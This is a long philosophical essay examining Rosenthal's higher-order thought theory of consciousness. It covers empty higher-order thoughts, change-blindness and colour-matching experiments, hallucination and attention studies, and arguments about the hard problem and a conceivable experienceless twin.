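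Farrell also argues that the looser meaning undermines one of higher-order theorists' main arguments. They infer from the "for" in Nagel's phrase that people are aware of their conscious states. But if there can be something it is like for Ana to see green when she is not seeing green, the phrase describes how she represents herself and gives no reason to think that people are aware of the states they are actually in.

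Block's contradiction still seems avoidable. Rosenthal can stop describing the missing visual state as conscious and say only that Ana has an experience as of seeing green. That is no more contradictory than hallucinating a dagger. But Block can reasonably doubt that a thought alone could give her such an experience, and Weisberg's distinction does not remove the doubt. Even if "phenomenal consciousness" just means experience, Ana might have none and only think she does.

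### Whether the target has to be real

Higher-order theorists can respond by agreeing with Block that Ana has no experience when her HOT is empty. Brown calls theories of this kind relational, because they require an existing first-order state that stands in the right relation to the HOT. Rosenthal's theory is nonrelational, since a suitable HOT is enough for experience.

Comparing a conscious state to a letter that somebody has read suits a relational theory better than Rosenthal's, because nobody can read a letter that does not exist. Rosenthal can still use the comparison for ordinary cases, but it does not support his verdict on empty HOTs.

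Berger objects that relational theorists must explain how a HOT gives its target the property of being conscious, since ordinary thoughts don't do this to their targets. Wilberg could answer that this property is relational, like the letter's. Berger himself accepts that a state gains such a property when a HOT accurately represents it.

His objection about reports is harder to dismiss. If Ana has an empty HOT and sincerely reports that she is seeing green, people would ordinarily take her word that she consciously sees green, and so would most experimenters. Wilberg agrees that it would seem to her that she was seeing green, so he has to say that this seeming is not enough for a conscious experience.

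Wilberg points out that people sometimes make up stories about their experiences without realising it, and that their reports may then be false. Berger replies that if someone is unaware of having made anything up, there is no reason to distinguish her conscious state from the one she seems to be in. But this assumes that a conscious experience is just how a person's mind seems to her. People learned to trust reports of seeing in a world where those who make them are usually in the visual states they describe, so it is unclear what this practice of trusting reports implies about someone who has no such state.

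Wilberg's positive evidence comes from words on the tip of the tongue. Someone may know that Joyce wrote a certain book but be unable to recall the name. She is aware that she knows the author's name, but her knowledge that it is Joyce is not conscious. Wilberg infers that a HOT must accurately represent the distinguishing features of its target. Berger answers that she simply has a different HOT, which represents her as knowing the author's name but not as knowing that it is Joyce. This seems right. The example supports the claim that what a HOT represents matters, but not that it must be accurate.

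Gennaro, like Kriegel, tries to guarantee that the awareness has a target by making the target part of the conscious state. For Kriegel, there is no conscious state if either the target or the awareness is missing. Weisberg and Rosenthal ask what holds the two parts together, and why the awareness could not occur alone. If it occurred alone, Ana would still be aware of herself as seeing green, and they think the transitivity principle, which Kriegel accepts, would imply that there was something it was like for her. Kriegel could reply that nobody is aware of what does not exist, such as a red apple when there is no apple. Weisberg and Rosenthal use "aware" in a looser sense, in which Macbeth is aware of a dagger even though there is no dagger.

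### What is conscious when the HOT is empty

A nonrelational theorist thinks Ana has an experience in the empty case, so the theorist still has to answer Block's question about what is conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that the conscious state is the one Ana's HOT represents her as being in, although that state does not exist. They use Gilbert Harman's example of Macbeth to try to make this less strange. The dagger is not there, but mentioning it is the natural way to explain how things seem to Macbeth.

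Wilberg objects that non-existent things cannot have real properties. Santa Claus is jolly only in the sense that people represent him as jolly. Likewise, Ana's missing visual state would be conscious only in the sense that she represented herself as being in it. That may be all Weisberg and Rosenthal mean, but then whatever is actually happening occurs in Ana or her HOT.

Brown gives the property to the HOT itself. He calls his view HOROR, for "higher-order representation of a representation", because the first-order states that HOTs represent are themselves representations. Berger and Brown compare it to how first-order representationalists, who explain what an experience is like by how it represents the world, can treat hallucination. When someone hallucinates red and nothing in front of her is red, these representationalists can identify the felt character with representing red instead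 of with the red represented. Brown's view provides the existing conscious state that Block asked for.

Weisberg and Rosenthal object that on Brown's view there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. Rosenthal's own view weakens this objection, because it holds that an empty higher-order thought (one about a pain that doesn't exist) would make things feel exactly as if the pain were there.

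Their stronger objection is that Ana is not aware of her higher-order thought (HOT), so no further higher-order state explains why the HOT is conscious. Berger and Brown reply that the transitivity principle specifies only when an experience occurs, not which item is conscious. This makes the view consistent with the principle, but Brown must then hold that the HOT is conscious as a direct result of what it represents. Weisberg and Rosenthal allow that their disagreement with Brown may be mainly about terms.

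Berger himself proposes that consciousness is a property of the person. A HOT represents the thinker as being in a state, so it makes Ana aware of herself, and she exists. She is wrong about one of her properties, as she might be aware of a red apple but take it to be green. Following Rosenthal, Berger holds that the whole phrase "being in a conscious state" names a property that a person has when she is suitably aware of herself as being in some state. This is his answer to the objection that being in a conscious state requires there to be a state that is conscious.

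This is the neatest of the three answers because it neither gives a real property to something that doesn't exist nor makes an unnoticed thought the conscious state. But Berger admits he does not know what evidence could favour it over the view that merely represented states are conscious. Both views, and Brown's, give the verdicts in Rosenthal's column of the table.

### The HOT carries the whole burden

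On the nonrelational theory, as Berger and Brown put it, "HOT duplicates are phenomenal duplicates". If Ana and Ben both have the suitable thought that they are seeing a certain green, their experiences are the same, even if Ana's visual state has mental red and Ben has no visual quality at all. Two people with exactly the same mental quality also have different experiences if one has the HOT that she is seeing red and the other has the HOT that she is seeing crimson.

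So on this view, the quality may help to cause felt character by helping to cause the HOT that represents it, but it is not part of what constitutes that character. Similarly, a portrait's sitter affects how the painting looks, but the finished canvas would look the same if the painter had imagined her. The quality space also helps to specify what HOTs represent, but Ben's HOT can pick out a place in it when he has no state that occupies that place.

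This makes the charge harder for Rosenthal to answer in one respect. A relational theorist can say that the state and the thought jointly produce an experience, as two notes form a minor third. Rosenthal cannot say this, because in the empty case there is only the thought. Adopting thick qualities would not help him either. Even if mental red already had some of the character of conscious red, Ana's HOT of green would still make her experience like seeing green.

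Critics therefore see the empty case as confirming the charge. Under the "divide and conquer" strategy, a theory of discrimination would explain the sensory side of experience, which seemed to leave less for the theory of awareness to explain. But if the quality can be absent while what it is like stays the same, the theory of awareness has to explain everything that is felt. It appeals to an unconscious thought with no sensory quality, and critics see no reason why Ana's thought that she is seeing green should make it feel to her as if she is.

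Defenders think the empty case is consistent with what the theory was meant to do. Rosenthal set out to explain how people's minds appear to them, and appearances in general can be wrong. Weisberg and Rosenthal also explain why error about one's own experience seems impossible. People do not usually notice their HOTs, so they do not see how they could be mistaken. They can use touch to check what they see, but they have no second, equally direct way to check how their minds appear. Weisberg and Rosenthal also trace the intuition that such error is impossible to a theoretical picture of conscious states as glowing "from the inside".

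That is a good reply to someone who finds the empty case absurd, but a critic can accept that Ana might be wrong about her own visual state and still press the charge by asking why being wrong in this way should be like seeing green. Rosenthal answers that for it to be like seeing green for Ana just is for it to appear to her that she is seeing green. Whether someone accepts his verdict on the empty case depends on whether they accept this identification, so the case cannot independently support it.

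Evidence from actual perception could still help decide between Rosenthal and first-order theorists. Weisberg and Rosenthal argue that even occasional real mismatches, like those they find in change blindness (people's failure to notice large changes in what they are looking at), would strongly favour higher-order theories. A first-order theorist could reply that people in such cases have false beliefs about their experiences, not different experiences. Evidence that experience follows the HOT would also show only which state matters, not why that state is like anything for the person who has it.

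## Experiments on whether higher-order states fix what experience is like

Rosenthal believes an experiment has already produced cases like Ana's, in which someone has mental red but seems to herself to be seeing green. John Grimes presented the work in Vancouver in 1992. He showed people pictures of real-world scenes and altered the pictures during saccades, the rapid jumps the eyes make between points. Almost no signal from the retina reaches the visual cortex during a saccade, so viewers could not see the alteration happen.

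### Changes made during eye movements

Simons and Rensink (2005), in *Change blindness*, report that half of Grimes's observers failed to notice when two cowboys sitting on a bench exchanged heads. Rosenthal relies on a case that suits his purpose better, in which 18 per cent of participants missed an obvious change from green to red in the middle of the display.

Rosenthal reasons that after the saccade these participants' visual cortex received a signal from something red, so they had a visual state with mental red. They reported no change, so presumably it still seemed to them that they were seeing green. If he is right, the mismatch that Neander and Levine imagined actually happens, and what the experience is like depends on the higher-order awareness.

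A first-order theorist can accept the 18 per cent figure and explain it differently. Perhaps the object looked green to these participants before the saccade and red after it, and they failed to notice the difference. To notice it, they had to keep a record of the old colour and compare it with the new one. Simons and Rensink point out that the record may fade too soon or be stored in a place or form that the comparison cannot use, and that the comparison may not happen at all. They were warning researchers who had concluded from change blindness that people store very little of what they see. But their point also applies to Rosenthal's inference, since a failed comparison leaves open which colour the participants experienced.

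Simons and Rensink describe another experiment that makes this alternative easy to imagine. A building gradually disappeared from a photograph over 12 seconds, and many observers did not notice until they saw the original photograph again. It is natural to think that by the end they were experiencing a scene without the building, although they never experienced the building disappearing.

Research on saccades gives the alternative some support. According to *The Blanking Effect on Detecting Changes in Natural Scenes across Saccades*, earlier studies found that people detect changes much better if the screen goes blank just after the eye movement. This suggests that the visual system normally treats the world as unchanged, and uses its memory of the earlier scene only when there is strong evidence of a change. In *The Role of Fixation Position in Detecting Scene Changes Across Saccades*, viewers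 sometimes missed a change at first but noticed it when they looked at the same place again. In both cases, information about the old picture had apparently survived. The 18 per cent may likewise have had all the information they needed to notice the change, but not compared it.

Rosenthal considers this alternative implausible. He also says that a replication of Grimes's experiment has shown that awareness often retains the old content when people miss a change.

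### The replication

Grimes's equipment included cameras running at 1000 Hz and computers that could alter a picture as the eyes moved. Rensink (2018), in *To Have Seen or Not to Have Seen*, thinks this equipment is probably why nobody followed up the work immediately. The first replication is a preprint, *Change detection and saccades*, whose ten authors include Brian Odegaard, Francis Fallon and Rosenthal. Rosenthal notes in *Selected Publications* that he alone wrote one of its discussion sections.

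The team ran each of two experiments, using new pictures, at both the University of Florida and Lingnan University in Hong Kong. *Detecting changes in visual scenes during saccades*, an early account of the first experiment by Odegaard, Lee and colleagues, describes 42 participants, 21 at each university, who viewed 100 pictures. In half of the pictures, one object changed during a saccade. The participants' main task was to remember as many details as possible, but they also had to report any change they noticed.

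According to the preprint, participants missed about half of the changes. When they missed one, they were about equally likely to select the old feature or the new one as the feature they had been aware of. So Rosenthal is right that people often report the old content. But participants would also split evenly if they had no idea which version they had seen and guessed.

Participants' answers depended on where they looked, which is evidence against pure guessing. Those who did not look at the changed object after the change were more likely to select the old feature, and those who did were more likely to select the new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants miss 100 changes. In the 50 cases where they look at the object after the change, they select the old feature 15 times. In the 50 cases where they do not, they select it 35 times. Overall, they select the old and new features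 equally often, even though their answers depend on where they looked.

The 35 cases are weak evidence for Rosenthal. If a participant never looked directly at the new version, her visual state may have represented it poorly, and a first-order theorist would also expect her to report the old one. The 15 cases fit Rosenthal's description better, because the participant looked straight at the new version and still selected the old one. But she might have guessed, or answered from her memory of the picture, which she was trying to memorise.

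Confidence ratings could help distinguish someone who is guessing from someone to whom the object still seemed green, since the guesser should be less sure. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Replication and Extension of Crucial John Grimes Experiment* describes six planned experiments whose measures include how confidence relates to accuracy.

In the preprint's second experiment, participants more often noticed changes that altered the meaning of a scene or introduced something out of place. This result fits both first-order theories and Rosenthal's. A first-order theorist can say that people are more likely to compare the old and new versions when the difference matters, and Rosenthal can say that important changes are more likely to update people's awareness.

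Rosenthal also needs evidence that the visual state registered the new colour. He cites experiments by Diego Fernandez-Duque and Ian Thornton to show that people unconsciously register changes they consciously miss. Ramey, Henderson and Yonelinas (2022), in *Eye movements dissociate between perceiving, sensing, and unconscious change detection in scenes*, distinguish such cases, in which the change affects behaviour, from "sensing", in which someone knows that something changed but cannot say what. But a visual system that registers a change from green to red must have had information about both colours, and the participant could have experienced either one. Rosenthal's strongest evidence would be a trial in which she looks at the object and sincerely says that it is still green, while her guesses about its colour, or her later responses, reveal mental red.

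A further possibility is that the visual state never contained the change. In *Attention in crisis*, George and Flombaum (2026) studied the flicker task, in which a picture and an altered version alternate with brief blanks between them. Using three experiments and a set of simulations, they could explain much of people's difficulty spotting the change by how the visual system pools information, without assuming that attention has a limited capacity. If pooling removes the difference between two pictures, the visual states do not differ, and there is no difference for a HOT to misrepresent. Pooling seems unlikely to turn a large red object green, though, so this is a greater problem for other examples of change blindness than for Rosenthal's.

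### Matching colours that people judge the same

Rosenthal's other main example, Raffman's matching task, does not depend on memory across a saccade. Raffman used a series of coloured patches in which some neighbours were identical and others differed by less than participants could consciously notice. When neighbours differed, the second had a longer wavelength. If participants judged a pair to be the same, they saw a disk in the hue of one of the two patches, chosen at random, and adjusted it to match the pair.

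Rosenthal thinks the settings followed the wavelengths because of differences in quality that did not appear to the participants. He argues that these differences must belong to mental qualities, because the participants saw all the patches consciously.

But differences too small to notice can add up. Suppose each new hue in the series is half a just-noticeable difference (JND) from the last. A participant would judge every pair of neighbours to be the same, but after ten steps the hue would have moved by five JNDs, and she could easily tell the last patch from the first. Her settings would rise along the series, but her experience might change too. She gives only one setting for each pair, so the settings do not directly show a difference between two patches that she judged the same.

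Rosenthal could reply that if neighbouring patches appear identical all along the series, the first and last must appear identical too. This assumes that a judgment of "same" means the patches appeared to have exactly the same hue, but it may mean only that no difference was apparent. Raffman's results show that people's judgments of sameness are coarser than the states that guide their matching. They show that awareness is coarser as well only if we assume that people can judge every difference they are aware of.

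An experiment by Arnaud Beauny and colleagues, which Rosenthal also cites, avoids the problem of accumulation. They showed stimuli so briefly that participants could tell that something was there but could not say what it was. When they had to choose, participants identified the stimuli well above chance. Rosenthal takes this to mean that the participants' states were conscious in some respects and unconscious in others. A critic could say that participants did experience what the stimulus was, but too faintly to trust the experience. The two interpretations are hard to separate because both predict accurate guesses from people who think they do not know.

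### Hallucinations after damage to the visual cortex

Lau and Brown look for real examples of the empty case. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have vivid visual hallucinations, such as faces and geometrical designs. They usually describe the hallucinations clearly and accept that the objects are not there. In a rare form of the syndrome, the hallucinations follow damage to the back of the brain, including the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes.

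Lau and Brown identify first-order representations with activity in early sensory areas that represents what someone perceives. Block favours the view that conscious vision depends on signals returning to V1. On this view, signals about a moving object travel from V1 to an area specialised for motion, and the person consciously sees the motion when activity there feeds back to V1. If that is right, patients without a working V1 lack the first-order representations that vision requires. They still report vivid experiences, so Lau and Brown think that higher-order states may produce these experiences without a first-order representation as their target.

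A defender of the first-order view could say that the patients merely think they are having visual experiences. Lau and Brown find this outlandish. The patients are mostly cognitively intact, and researchers can ask them about a hallucination while it is happening. There seems to be no more reason to doubt them than to doubt anyone else who reports seeing something.

A better response is that the rest of the visual cortex produces the hallucinations. None of the patients Lau and Brown discuss had lost all of it, and they accept that visual areas outside V1 could plausibly represent the faces and shapes patients describe. They also think the first-order view is more credible if it locates conscious vision there. The cases therefore count against the claim that vision needs feedback to V1, but not against first-order theories in general. The cases also need not be empty ones for Rosenthal,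 since the surviving areas may supply the mental qualities that a HOT represents.

Lau and Brown reply that this retreat creates a problem for Block. He thinks experience depends on the biology of the first-order state, and feedback to V1 at least looked like a special biological process. If he no longer requires that feedback, he has to say what is special about activity in the other visual areas, which sometimes occurs without consciousness. That demand is fair, but first-order theorists who explain experience by what a state represents and how the rest of the mind can use it do not need a special biological process.

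### Seeing more than the signal supports

Their second example concerns cases in which a first-order representation exists but seems too weak to account for what people report. In an experiment that Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues published in 2011, participants looked for striped patterns, called gratings, in places they were or were not attending to. The experimenters gave the unattended gratings a stronger contrast so that participants could tell gratings from noise equally well in both places. Participants still reported seeing a grating more often in the unattended place, whether or not one was there. In a second task, they judged which way the gratings tilted. They were no more accurate in the unattended place, but rated the gratings there as more visible.

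The measure that the experimenters equated is d′, which compares the average strength of the internal signal when a target is present (μₛ) with its average strength when there is none (μₙ), relative to how much the signal varies (σ):

d′ = (μₛ − μₙ) / σ

Rahnev and colleagues explain their results by supposing that inattention makes the signal more variable and that people use a single threshold for both places. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that the signal is normally distributed and that people say "yes" whenever it exceeds 1.5.

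| | Attended place | Unattended place |
|---|---|---|
| Average signal, no grating | 0 | 0 |
| Average signal, grating present | 1 | 2 |
| Variability (σ) | 1 | 2 |
| d′ | 1 | 1 |
| "Yes" when there is no grating | 7% | 23% |
| "Yes" when there is a grating | 31% | 60% |

The signals are equally informative in the two places, but the more variable signal crosses the threshold more often. Lau and Brown count the threshold as higher-order because setting it requires information about the person's own perceptual signals, such as how active they are when no target is present. In a related brain-imaging study, people were more confident when activity in areas that control attention was low, but they were no more accurate, and average activity in early visual areas was no higher. Their reports therefore varied without a matching change in these first-order measures.

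The usual objection is that the threshold determines what people say rather than what they experience. Lau and Brown reply that people say "yes" more often and also give higher visibility ratings, and that the effect persisted when participants received feedback on every trial. The feedback makes a deliberate strategy unlikely. But the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the model both depend on whether the signal crosses a threshold, so an automatic bias in judgment would affect both.

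Even if inattention does change experience, the result is only limited support for Rosenthal's theory. A threshold can reflect how variable a signal is without being a thought that one is seeing a grating. The result fits Lau's own theory better, because in that theory the higher level distinguishes real perceptions from noise.

Lau and Brown think something similar happens at the edge of ordinary vision. When they glance at an unfamiliar scene, all of it seems to them to have colour and some detail, although the retina and its connections to V1 seem to provide too little information for this. Rosenthal, Lau and others also discussed such effects, which they call "subjective inflation", in a 2019 paper.

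A first-order theorist can suggest that the visual system fills in missing detail, making the first-order state richer than the input from the eye. Lau and Brown think memory probably could not do this instantly for a new scene, but general expectations might help, since people know that grass is usually green. Nautilus describes an experiment that casts doubt on filling-in. People detected changes better in familiar images than in unfamiliar ones, whereas researchers would have expected the reverse if memory were filling the gaps. The result suggests that people can take in more of the visual field than change-blindness studies imply, which would leave less inflation to explain.

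### Whether experience outruns awareness

Block uses a similar impression of richness against higher-order theories. In a 1960 experiment, George Sperling briefly showed people twelve letters in three rows of four. They said they had seen all twelve but could name only three or four. When a tone sounded just after the letters disappeared to tell them which row to report, they could name three or four letters from that row. Since they did not know in advance which row it would be, they must have retained information about most of the letters.

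Block thinks the participants consciously experienced the details of all twelve letters but could report only a few. Rosenthal thinks they retained most of the details unconsciously, and that people's own impressions are a poor guide to how they did the task. He points to a later study in which participants took all the items for letters or digits even when a few were neither. This suggests that their experience was less specific than it seemed to them, although expectation could also have changed how they saw those few items.

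Lau and Brown suggest that a higher-order thought can represent someone as clearly seeing twelve letters without representing which letters they are. It would then seem to her that she saw everything in detail, although few of the details were conscious. This explains how experience can seem rich without an equally detailed higher-order thought. It is less clear that seeming to see twelve particular letters could consist in a thought that doesn't specify them. Lau and Brown accept that future studies may have to establish whether the retained information is conscious.

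### Evidence about the prefrontal cortex

Lau and Brown place higher-order states mainly in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Block argues that experience is richer than the prefrontal system could support, because the visual areas at the back of the brain have greater capacity and finer resolution. But if a higher-order thought can represent detail without specifying it, the difference in capacity does not show which view is right.

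Activity outside the front of the brain also accompanies awareness. *Sensing and seeing associated with overlapping occipitoparietal activation in simultaneous EEG-fMRI* compared trials on which people saw a change between two pictures, or merely sensed one, with trials on which they missed it. Both seeing and sensing went with activity towards the back of the brain. This is compatible with Lau and Brown's view, since they allow that the parietal cortex may also contain higher-order states. The experiment also concerned awareness of a change, which someone could lack while fully experiencing the colours in both pictures.

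If people could have normal experiences without any relevant prefrontal activity, Lau and Brown would be wrong about where higher-order states are. Rosenthal defines a higher-order thought by what it represents and how it arises, so his theory could survive if these states turned out to be elsewhere. But if its defenders proposed a new location after every unfavourable result, the theory would make few predictions about the brain.

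Finding prefrontal activity whenever people have an experience would not be enough to support higher-order theories. The activity might reflect judging or reporting the experience. It would also fit global workspace theory, on which a state is conscious if its content is available to many other mental processes. Rosenthal objects that we consciously see things at the edge of vision whose details are very unlikely to be available in this way, though a workspace theorist could question how much of that detail is conscious.

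To support a higher-order theory over these rivals, an experiment would have to find activity that represents the person's own state, not just the colour in front of her. For example, one pattern might occur when Ana sees green and another when she imagines the same green. Suppose the first pattern matched her reports of seeing green on every trial, even when her visual cortex was responding to red, and producing it artificially made her report seeing green. This would be strong evidence that higher-order states determine which colour she experiences, and a first-order theorist would struggle to explain it. A critic could accept all of this and still ask why that activity should be like anything for Ana, unless finding what experience depends on is enough to explain experience.

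## Whether an explanation of experience must make the link evident

Suppose experimenters did find activity in Ana's brain that determined which colour she experienced. They would then know what to change to make a red light look green to her. Klein and Barron think a materialist can resolve the hard problem with such knowledge. On their interventionist view, scientists explain something, roughly, by finding out how it would change if they changed something else.

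Rosenthal's critics think that anyone who understands a successful explanation of experience should be able to see why there could not be a creature with all of Ana's higher-order thoughts (HOTs) but no experience. For them, evidence that HOTs control experience is not enough, because a child can learn that a switch controls the hall light without having any idea why it does. The experimenters also have to rely on what Ana tells them, and the critics think that a creature with her HOTs but no experience would tell them exactly the same things.

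### A twin with every thought and no experience

Carruthers describes the test that Chalmers applies to explanations of this kind. Our concept of a thing determines what an explanation of it must account for. The concept of life, for example, includes reproduction and metabolism. Once biochemists have shown how a bacterium's molecules carry out these functions, nobody who understands the explanation can coherently suppose that the molecules do all this but the bacterium is not alive.

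To apply the test to Rosenthal's theory, let H be a full description of Ana's mental qualities and HOTs, and let E be the claim that there is something it is like to be her. The requirement is then:

The theory explains E only if nobody can coherently conceive of (H and not E).

To describe H without E coherently, a critic needs a description that stays free of contradiction however carefully people think about it. Picturing this is not enough, because someone can also picture a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, even though Euclid's proof shows that the existence of such a number would be a contradiction.

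The critic imagines a twin of Ana who is looking at sample 5 in the row of coloured lights. The twin's visual state has the quality q5, and she thinks, without being aware of any inference, that she is seeing that shade of orange. If someone asks her about the colour, she says that it looks a little paler than an apricot. The critic adds that there is nothing it is like to be the twin, and finds no contradiction in this description.

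According to Chalmers, any further detail about the twin's thoughts would concern only what they represent and what they do. He holds that our concept of a felt colour is just an ability to recognise the feel when we have it, so we could not infer from such detail that the feel must be there.

Rosenthal requires a HOT to *seem* unmediated, but he means only that the person is not aware of inferring the thought, and the twin isn't aware of inferring hers either. If he meant that the thought must feel unmediated, H would already contain E and the theory would pass the test trivially.

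A zombie shares all of a person's physical properties, but the twin has to share only Ana's qualities and HOTs, so even a materialist might find her conceivable. Block thinks experience depends on the biology of the brain, so he could imagine a twin made of some other material. He would be doubting Rosenthal's theory without claiming that experience is separate from everything physical. But critics who press the charge think they could conceive of the twin even if experiments had convinced them that people have experiences when and only when they have suitable HOTs.

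The charge against Rosenthal needs only the conclusion that the theory leaves E unexplained, though a critic can go further. Chalmers (2013), in *Strong necessities and the mind–body problem*, describes arguments against materialism as starting from an epistemic gap, a gap in what someone could work out from the physical facts. He uses his zombie argument to conclude further that experience is not physical, a step Levine does not take.

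Rosenthal identifies what an experience is like with how one's own mind appears to one, so he could try to show that the twin is incoherent. But "appears" is ambiguous here too. If the twin's inclination to think that she is seeing orange is enough for it to appear so to her, a critic can still suppose that this feels like nothing. If appearing requires more than that, the critic can accept that the twin has all her thoughts but deny that anything appears to her.

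Rosenthal may be right that an appearance involves only a visual state and a suitable awareness of it, but this is part of his theory, and nobody could discover it just by reflecting on the word "appearance". So the theory seems to fail the test as critics state it, and he does better to reject the test.

### Whether a theory can overrule the intuition

Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, reject this requirement. They say it is unclear how brain processes could result in experience because we have no widely accepted theory of what makes a mental state conscious. Once we have such a theory, they think, the rest of the explanation will be straightforward. They therefore say that people who think the hard problem stands in the way of any theory of consciousness have the order backward.

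They stress that scientists explain things in steps, and that nobody would try to explain the nature of animals directly from the structure of atoms. Carruthers similarly argues that life would still look like an insoluble problem if biologists had to explain it from the behaviour of subatomic particles. Both comparisons are fair warnings against trying to explain experience directly from neurons. But the critic's question about the twin concerns a single step, from HOTs to experience, and Rosenthal proposes no steps in between.

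Rosenthal and Weisberg's main example is water. Intuition alone could never have shown how water could be H2O, but chemists established that it is, and the identity is now common knowledge. If the failure of intuition were enough to create a hard problem, there would be one about water and about many other things that scientists understand well. The same goes for heat, which is the motion of molecules, although it hardly seems like motion to someone warming her hands.

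This comparison is weaker than it looks, because critics let H include as much theory as Rosenthal likes and so do not ask anyone to rely on unaided intuition. From everything chemists know about H2O molecules, including how they slide past one another at room temperature, one can work out that a glassful of them would pour, evaporate and put out a match. Nobody who followed this reasoning could coherently suppose that the glass held the molecules but no liquid. Critics say that nothing comparable happens when they learn more about the twin's thoughts.

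Water may not pass the test so easily. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers’ ‘The Meta-Problem of Consciousness’*, cites Levine's observation that Chalmers and Jackson, when pressed, claim that all facts other than those about experience follow from the physical facts together with facts about experience, rather than from the physical facts alone. This matters for water because people recognise it partly by how it looks and tastes. But it gives Rosenthal little help, since the missing premise about water would itself be about experience.

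Rosenthal and Weisberg argue more persuasively that thought experiments about zombies or about Jackson's Mary require people to imagine a completed science, which nobody has the cognitive tools to do. Someone in 1700 might have claimed to conceive of a world with all the same matter as ours but no life. She would have been wrong about what she had conceived, because she did not know what matter could do. People who think they can conceive of Ana's twin may be making the same mistake. Critics answer that they already know a better theory would add only more facts of the same kind, about representation and function. That answer depends on their assumption that the concept of experience is not a functional one.

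### Kripke's reason for treating pain differently

In lectures he gave in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that pain differs from heat. He held that if heat is the motion of molecules, it could not have been anything else, and he thought we can explain why it mistakenly seems that it could have been. We recognise heat by a sensation of warmth, and we are really imagining a world in which something else causes that sensation, or in which moving molecules do not cause it.

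This explanation doesn't carry over to pain. Something could feel like heat without being heat, but Kripke thought that anything that feels like pain is pain. So when someone imagines a brain process without pain, we cannot say that she has merely imagined the process without the feeling by which we recognise pain, because on his view that feeling is the pain.

Rosenthal thinks that pains can occur unconsciously, so he has to separate a pain from its feeling, much as Kripke separates heat from the sensation of warmth. He and Weisberg accept that the feeling may be essential to a pain when the pain is conscious, but they deny that the feeling reveals what pain is.

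This restores the comparison between pain and heat, but Kripke's point also applies to the feeling. On Rosenthal's theory, for Ana to feel as if she is in pain is for her to have a certain HOT. It still seems possible to have the HOT without the feeling, and we can't explain this away, because we don't recognise the feeling by means of a second feeling.

Rosenthal could look for an explanation in how people imagine pains and HOTs. Someone who imagines a pain hurting imagines it as a HOT would represent it, but she does not imagine the HOT itself, because people rarely notice theirs. She thinks of the twin's HOT from the outside, as a thought in someone's head. The hurting and the HOT would then seem separable even if they were the same thing. *On Chalmers on the Meta-Problem* defends a related idea, that thinking about consciousness activates consciousness itself and so encourages the mistaken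 belief that a thought about a brain state must be about something else. Such explanations are credible, but anyone who gives one concedes that people can conceive of the twin and denies only that she is possible.

### Concepts that rule out an explanation

Rosenthal and Weisberg would rather not concede so much. They divide concepts of consciousness into inscrutable and scrutable ones. An inscrutable concept entails that we can explain consciousness only in terms that mean roughly the same thing, such as "subjective" or "what it is like". A scrutable concept leaves open the possibility of explaining consciousness in other terms. They think that Nagel, Jackson, Block, Levine and Chalmers all use inscrutable concepts, and that the hard problem depends on such concepts.

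Rosenthal and Weisberg then consider what could justify an inscrutable concept. Some philosophers appeal to revelation, the doctrine that being in a conscious state shows a person the whole nature of that state. Rosenthal and Weisberg find this implausibly strong, since people can be wrong even about which conscious state they are in. Levine appeals to introspection, in which experienced qualities seem "substantive and determinate", like real things with a fixed character rather than dispositions or relations. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that functional properties might merely appear that way. This is a good reply to an argument from introspection, but they still have to explain the appearance.

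Their own definition makes the division less useful against the critic. They call a concept scrutable if it is at least neutral about whether an explanation is possible. The concept Chalmers describes, an ability to recognise a feel, seems neutral in this way, since it contains nothing about function and nothing that rules function out. Someone can therefore start with a scrutable concept, consider Rosenthal's theory with an open mind, and still fail to see why the twin should feel anything.

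Rosenthal and Weisberg ask a similar question themselves when they discuss the global workspace theory, which explains consciousness by how widely the mind makes a state's content available. They say it is reasonable to ask why this availability should lead to there being something it is like for a person. They add that the question is a request for a connection between the theory and our ordinary understanding of experience, and does not presuppose an inscrutable concept.

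If they can fairly ask workspace theorists this question, critics can fairly ask Rosenthal too. He would say that he can answer it and workspace theorists can't, because people ordinarily think of a conscious state as one they are aware of being in. This does bring his theory closer to ordinary thought. But it supports the claim that people are aware of their conscious states, and critics can accept that while doubting that the awareness is all there is to experience.

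The chapter also limits how Rosenthal can defend his own identification of experience with mental appearance. Some materialists identify experience with a brain process and refuse to explain why the two are identical, on the grounds that a thing just is what it is, as Samuel Clemens is Mark Twain. Rosenthal and Weisberg object that scientists came to accept identities like this only when they had a theory that explained something. For example, the structure of DNA removed the temptation to posit a special force behind heredity. By the same standard, Rosenthal has to justify his identification by what it explains, and can't just say that identities need no explanation.

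Rosenthal does claim one advantage over critics who build consciousness into the qualities themselves. He argues in *Qualities and Consciousness* that, on their view, consciousness alone settles what a mental quality is, which makes the quality mysterious and creates the appearance of a gap. This seems right about Block, for whom every sensory quality is felt. The argument does not help with the case of the twin, because the critic who describes her has already accepted that q5 can occur unfelt.

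### A gap in our concepts

Carruthers concedes that people can conceive of creatures like the twin, and that no explanation of experience will be immediately satisfying. He attributes this to our concepts. We recognise the feel of red directly, so we can always think of it as absent, whatever theory of the mind we accept. But he holds that an explanation has to account for properties in the world, and that scientists may discover that a property we recognise directly is the same as one we describe by its function.

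He does not abandon the idea that explanation requires a tight connection. He agrees with Chalmers that the explained facts could not have been different while the facts that explain them, and the laws of nature, stayed the same. So he keeps a requirement like the critics', but it concerns what is possible instead of what people can conceive of:

The theory explains E only if (H and not E) is not *possible*.

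For Carruthers's own theory, H would refer to percepts that are available to a mind-reading system, not to actual higher-order thoughts, but Rosenthal could adopt the same requirement. People cannot check it by seeing what they can imagine, because imagination is a poor guide to what is possible when a concept contains so little. Carruthers adds that the person in his chick-sorting example would probably reject the idea of physically identical chicks in different groups, because she knows that she is detecting something through her hands and that it must have physical effects on them. Most people have no comparable beliefs about how introspection works, so nothing stops them from imagining experience varying independently of the physical facts.

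This is a good explanation of how the twin could be conceivable but impossible. But it gives no reason to think that she is impossible, and a supporter of almost any theory could use it. Someone who identified experience with neurons firing forty times a second could also say that the gap was only in our concepts. Carruthers thinks the double content of conscious percepts explains why they have a subjective side, so he does not rest his case on the conceptual gap alone. Rosenthal likewise needs independent support for his theory.

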